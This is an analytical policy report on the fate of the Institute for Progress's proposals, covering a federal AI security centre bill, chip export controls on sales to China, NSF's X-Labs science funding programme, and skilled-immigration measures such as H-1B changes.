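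On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre by law, and members added interpretability research to its duties. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million appropriated for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until members could agree on a figure.

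The bill also provides for a study of whether to make the centre a separate agency within the Commerce Department, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The committee's chairman linked the bill to the AI Action Plan, while MeriTalk traced the idea of a permanent centre to the House task force that Obernolte co-led. In its comment, IFP asked the administration to change AISI's mission but did not ask Congress for a law.

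The centre has kept working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks of using AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The article uses a slightly different acronym for the centre.

The Energy Department has chosen four federal sites for data centres. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease. Two other projects, in Virginia and Ohio, have entered FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or shorter permitting times that it could attribute to the plan.

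A small version of IFP's bargain appeared in September 2025, when the Energy Department invited companies to build data centres at Idaho National Laboratory and, according to Statecraft, required each proposal to include a security plan. The government has also drafted advice on securing AI data centres and ordered a roadmap for high-security computing, but neither is the working pilot IFP wanted.

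**Chips.** In April 2025, a month after IFP submitted its comment, the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as IFP wanted, by requiring a licence. Nvidia said the requirement also covered other chips with the same memory bandwidth, which is similar to the test IFP had proposed. The administration reversed itself in July, the month it published the plan. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, and the Commerce Department set out the terms in January 2026.

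IFP opposed the H20 sales and published an analysis of the possible effects of H200 exports. It estimated that without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity in 2026. According to a Foreign Affairs passage that IFP quoted, aggressive H200 sales could shrink that lead to a single-digit multiple or erase it. China's government then restricted purchases of American chips, so how many chips China gets doesn't depend only on Washington's decisions.

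In May 2025, the administration abandoned President Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips, and with it the 1,700-chip exception that IFP had wanted to amend. It also approved the sales to China. The Wilson Center understated these changes when it wrote that the administration had not yet made major revisions to the chip controls it inherited from Biden.

Work on location checks for chips has moved slowly. Ball said the plan's commitment to exploring them was sincere, but he didn't know what was technically feasible or whether the checks would create a security weakness. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate where its chips are. In June 2026 David Feith was still urging the Senate to make anti-smuggling safeguards mandatory.

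**Open models.** The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that the United States had no competitive alternative to Chinese open models at the price and performance customers wanted. IFP had warned of this danger and proposed prizes, which the plan left out. But the prizes were for scientific uses and reliability, so they might not have helped American developers compete on price. Free hosting would have addressed cost more directly.

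### Whose ideas were they?

The White House received 10,068 submissions for the plan, and many made the same requests as IFP. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found repeated calls for data centres on federal land, a bigger BIS budget, export controls on the H20, and location tracking for chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, IFP's ally on the right, also asked for Special Compute Zones.

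President Biden had already ordered agencies to look for possible sites on federal land in January 2025, before IFP filed its comment. The Energy Department named 16 that April, three months before the plan came out.

Other groups have claimed success too. The ARC Prize Foundation (2025), which runs a contest that IFP's comment cited as a model, said all three of its recommendations "made it into the final plan". These included support for independent testing organisations and American leadership on global standards. When requests are that broad, several groups can claim credit for the same paragraph of the plan.

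IFP may have influenced the plan, but Ball's account of his sources doesn't confirm it. He told Statecraft that many comments were "very helpful" and a smaller number extremely so. He singled out specific, practical ones about power for data centres, but didn't say who had written them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said he had met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, while preparing the plan. He also said he had done most of the research behind it before joining the White House.

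IFP did have personal access to him. Santi Ruiz of IFP, who interviewed him, was a friend and trivia teammate. The two had talked a few weeks after he started the job about how to be effective in government, which is different from agreeing on the plan's contents.

IFP also made other submissions easier to search. It first published a database of 33 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative, a group that promotes open-source software. After the White House released all the submissions, IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 sent by organisations, and published them on aiactionplan.org, sorted by topic and by the agency that would have to act. Most of the other submissions were short, negative comments from individuals, and about 95% of individ­uals' submissions concerned AI and copyright.

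The database was useful to researchers and to groups that wanted their ideas noticed. It also let IFP frame the debate a little, because the published summary focused on popular topics that overlapped with IFP's interests. But the database probably came too late to change much of the plan. IFP launched the full version on April 29, 2025, and Ball said that by late April his draft was already about 75% similar to the final plan.

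## What became of the proposals on science funding and immigration?

The NSF turned X-Labs into a federal programme in 2026, but made it smaller and more commercial than Watney had proposed. Congress has not passed the green card measures IFP supported, and the Trump administration has mostly moved in the opposite direction on immigration.

### Watney's case against project grants

Most federal research money reaches university scientists through small grants for single projects. In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, his chapter of the 2025 techno-industrial playbook, Watney argued that these grants have served the country well but suit a shrinking share of science. They work poorly for research that needs large teams, expensive equipment and years of continuity. Scientists can wait 20 months for the money, and they report spending nearly half their time on grant paperwork.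 The average age at which scientists win their first R01, the standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is 43.

His examples of what this system misses include the Allen Institute's map of gene activity in the brain and Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA from 128,000 genomes. Philanthropists paid for both. These cases show that independent institutes can do important work, but Watney picked them because they succeeded. His table of historical models, which runs from Bell Labs to wartime Los Alamos, includes no failed labs, so it doesn't help much in judging whether a federal agency could pick successful ones in advance.

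Watney's alternative was X-Labs, funded through four kinds of award:

- X01 would support basic science institutes that choose their own questions.
- X02 would pay teams to remove a specific bottleneck, such as a missing dataset or instrument.
- X03 would fund organisations that find promising scientists and pass the money on to them.
- X04 would give new teams $1–3 million to plan an institute before applying for full funding.

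The playbook called for at least 20 labs by 2026, paid for out of the existing budgets of the NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. That August, Watney's *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* raised the number to 25 and rebuilt the argument around AI for science, which needs biologists, software engineers and a lot of computing power together. The terms hardly changed. In both versions, each lab would get $10–50 million a year for seven years, and no more than 70% of labs could renew. The cap would make room for new labs, but if more than 70% of labs did well, it would also close some good ones.

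### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

On December 12, 2025, NSF (2025) announced an initiative called Tech Labs and asked for public comments. The same day, The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by Watney, *NSF Tech Labs*, in which he said the programme would spend up to $1 billion over five years, in awards of $10–50 million a year. That was the range he had proposed himself, and the timing suggests that he knew about the plan beforehand. He thought it could appeal to both parties, because Republicans wanted to fund research outside universities and Democrats wanted to see the CHIPS and Science Act carried out.

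In May 2026 NSF launched the programme as X-Labs, Watney's name for it, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. The total is larger than in the earlier plan, but the yearly average fell from $200 million to $150 million.

At Watney's price of $10 million to $50 million per lab per year, $150 million a year would pay for three to 15 labs. The 25 labs he proposed would have cost $250 million to $1.25 billion a year, which he expected three agencies to share. The NSF has announced five topics, and staff said at the Tech Labs stage that they would choose one or two teams per topic for full funding, which would make five to ten labs.

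A bill in the House would create a separate X-Labs programme at NIH. It follows Watney's design more closely than the NSF does:

| | Watney, August 2025 | NSF programme | NIH bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 25 labs across three agencies | Up to $1.5 billion over ten years | No fixed budget |
| Yearly funding per lab | $10–50 million | Up to $50 million | $5–50 million |
| Length of award | Seven years | At least four years in the original plan | Seven years |
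| Planning money | $1–3 million over two years | Up to $1.5 million for nine months | $1–5 million a year for up to three years |
| Open-ended basic research | Yes | No, NSF sets the topics | Yes |
| Money to pass on to other scientists | Yes | No | Yes |

The NSF is running X-Labs under other transaction authority, which lets it sign flexible agreements. Watney raised this authority with Congress in 2023. The agency will pay each team for reaching agreed milestones, and it can add new topics under one standing call for proposals. Watney had warned that such agreements take skill to write, and he suggested hiring people who had written them at DARPA and NASA.

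### A more commercial purpose

The NSF wants its labs to go beyond papers and datasets to produce "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will pay to expand. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the directorate in charge, described the goal as crossing the "valley of death" between a working prototype and a product, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*. The first two topics were scientific instruments and parts for quantum computers. The NSF later added AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

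This is close to Watney's X02 award and has little in common with X01, which would let scientists follow their curiosity. He noticed this difference early and told Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, that he "would love to see these models be applied to more blue sky, basic research". He also named two difficulties. A large award makes it more important to "bet on the right team", and the agency has to supervise that team while leaving it free to work. He wanted the NSF to collect data and compare the results with those of ordinary grants, since "it's not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail".

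The White House has since endorsed more of his framework. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report to the president, Kratsios (2026) backed X-Labs for breaking specific bottlenecks and, separately, "curiosity-driven institutes" for long-term basic research. He also recommended letting some scientists hand out federal money to others, as in X03. So far only the NSF has a programme, but a budget memo accompanying the report directs agencies to carry out its recommendations, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

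### Where the idea came from

The NSF says that "emerging and established think tanks", metascience experts and study commissions informed the programme's design, but names none of them. Correa (2026) writes in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* that "sharp policy thinking from Caleb Watney" nudged the programme along. Daniel Correa runs the Federation of American Scientists and knows the field well, but he also sits on IFP's board.

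Correa says the idea predates Watney's proposal. In 2020 he helped promote a plan by Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques for "focused research organisations", non-profits that solve one technical problem and then close. Marblestone and Rodriques wanted federal agencies to pay for them, but Correa found that the agencies weren't ready. Philanthropists funded the first ones instead, and the non-profit Convergent Research has since launched ten. Watney cited this work, along with Ben Reinhardt's 2022 article for IFP, "Fund Organizations, Not Projects". The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to research funding, lists Watney's essay among several precursors, along with Jeffrey Tsao's proposal for a "Bell Labs X".

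Watney's distinct contribution was to present these models as a federal programme, with prices, award types and a legal route under existing law. The NSF adopted the name, price range and legal route. According to Woods (2026), in *The Institute for Progress and Science*, IFP also had access to the agency through a research partnership the two announced in September 2023, which was set up to run experiments on how the NSF reviews and funds research.

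### Critics and budget cuts

Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers find grants, wrote her article partly to warn them that a university can lead a team through the planning phase but must then spin the lab out as an independent organisation with full-time staff. NSF officials have said a researcher's existing employer could still pay the researcher's salary and be reimbursed. One of Woods's readers complained that IFP appeared to have no actual scientists, and said the "bizarre" call for proposals now made sense.

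Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, argued in the journal Science that government funding may be the wrong way to expand independent labs. His scepticism is more credible because his own research found that funding "people not projects" at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute encouraged novel work. Block-funded institutes can also develop bureaucracies and favourites of their own. Project grants at least let a scientist move to another university or try another funder, and they pay for much of the country's graduate training.

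The fiercest dispute is over where the NSF got the money for X-Labs. The agency cut hundreds of its basic science programmes by 20–30% or more in 2026, although its total budget had fallen only 3%. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that unnamed people inside and outside the agency suspected it was freeing up money for X-Labs. Correa called this inaccurate and said the money came from the budget of the technology directorate that runs the programme. But van Deelen (2026) noted in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* that the 2026 budget had contained no funding for X-Labs. Neither side has published the internal budget figures that would show where the money came from.

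The administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 55% in 2027, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough*. Senate appropriators have instead proposed a modest increase. Watney presented X-Labs as an addition to ordinary grants and wanted them to receive about 1% of the three agencies' science budgets. The programme takes about 2% of the NSF's current budget, and would take more than 4% if Congress made the cut and the NSF kept spending $150 million a year on X-Labs.

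### No labs yet

The NSF had listed no awards on its programme page by late November 2026, although officials had hoped to choose teams in the first half of the year. The planning phase was due to start in December and last nine months, according to R&D World, so the first full-sized lab is unlikely to open before September 2027. A University of Colorado Boulder notice to its researchers gives a February 2027 deadline for further proposals.

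The NIH bill, the *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has not advanced either. Josh Harder, a California Democrat, introduced it with Jay Obernolte on December 10, 2025, two days before the Tech Labs announcement. It copies Watney's four categories almost exactly, renaming them XL01 to XL04. Unlike his proposal, it would let universities apply, bar funded labs from competing for other federal research grants, and let NIH's director set the renewal cap.

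IFP "strongly endorses" the bill, according to *Harder Unveils Landmark Legislation to Supercharge Medical Breakthroughs at Top Science Agency* (Office of Rep. Josh Harder, 2026). NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told Harder at a March 2026 hearing that he was "very interested to work together" on X-Labs and other reforms, which is encouraging but not a commitment. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, records no action on the bill since its introduction. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

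### Immigration and the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which created the NSF's technology directorate, also nearly changed immigration law. The House version, the America COMPETES Act, would have exempted people with doctorates in science and engineering from the annual limits on green cards.

That spring, IFP's Jeremy Neufeld argued that keeping such people was a matter of national security. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to putting immigration in a bill about competitiveness, and negotiators dropped the exemption. IFP supported the idea but did not come up with it. House leaders unveiled their bill within a week of IFP's launch, and the Senate had passed a similar exemption in 2013 as part of a broader immigration bill that the House never passed.

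Watney oversaw the immigration team, but his own part in its work is hard to see. None of the dozen publications listed in IFP's biography of him is mainly about immigration, and Neufeld and his colleagues wrote the papers and spoke for the institute.

### Four requests and what happened to them

IFP's 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan included four main requests on talent. Agencies could carry out the first three without Congress.

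The first was to update Schedule A, the Labor Department's list of shortage occupations. An employer sponsoring someone for a green card must normally advertise the job and show that no qualified American wants it, which can add more than a year. Employers can skip that step for jobs on the list, which covers nurses and physical therapists but not AI engineers.

IFP also wanted clearer guidance on the O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual limit. Officers have wide discretion over what counts as extraordinary, so guidance can change who gets in without changing the law. Its third request was to let skilled workers renew their visas inside the United States. Many must otherwise travel to a consulate abroad and risk getting stuck there.

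Finally, IFP wanted to recover green cards that went unused in earlier years because of processing delays. Some lawyers think agencies could recover a few on their own, but recovering many would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023 had already covered the first three subjects. The Labor Department asked for advice on Schedule A that December, and IFP researchers proposed using an index of labour-market data to choose its occupations. The department added no occupations before Biden left office. The State Department let up to 20,000 H-1B workers renew their visas at home in a 2024 pilot, but did not make the programme permanent. The immigration service did the most, issuing clearer O-1 guidance in 2022, before the order, and again in January 2025.

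President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Two months later, IFP asked his administration to finish much of what Biden's had started, which probably did not help its case. The final plan left immigration out.

The Keep STEM Talent Act would exempt many foreign graduates of American science programmes from the green card limits, and the Healthcare Workforce Resilience Act would recover 40,000 unused green cards for nurses and doctors. Both bills have had Republican and Democratic sponsors, but neither has become law.

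### H-1B visas and the case for tighter limits

Employers want far more than the 85,000 new H-1B visas available to companies each year, so the government holds a lottery. Under a rule the Department of Homeland Security finalized in December 2025, applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those at the lowest get one. A worker's level depends only on how their wage compares with others in the same occupation and area, so an experienced worker in a poorly paid occupation can have better odds than a young AI engineer with a much higher salary. Partly because of flaws like this, Neufeld thought the administration's changes would defeat its own goals, but the administration went ahead with them.

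In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. A large company might pay that for a star researcher, but a start-up or university would struggle to afford it.

Supporters of tighter limits think employers use these visas to hire cheaper workers rather than workers with scarce skills. Trump noted in his proclamation on the fee that the number of foreign workers in science and technology had doubled between 2000 and 2019, to almost 2.5 million, while total employment in those fields grew by 44.5%. Those figures show that the foreign share rose, but not how many Americans would otherwise have had the jobs. The evidence on pay is better. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2020 that employers had assigned 60% of H-1B jobs to wage levels below the local median for the occupation.

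IFP accepts part of this complaint, as its 2026 comment on H-1B wage floors showed. But it wants to select better-paid immigrants, while the restrictionists want fewer immigrants.

Their objection is stronger against Schedule A than against the O-1, because an expanded list would let more employers skip the search for American workers. A shortage can also end before the government updates the list. Trump's proclamation cited 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, in a field that employers had long described as short of workers.
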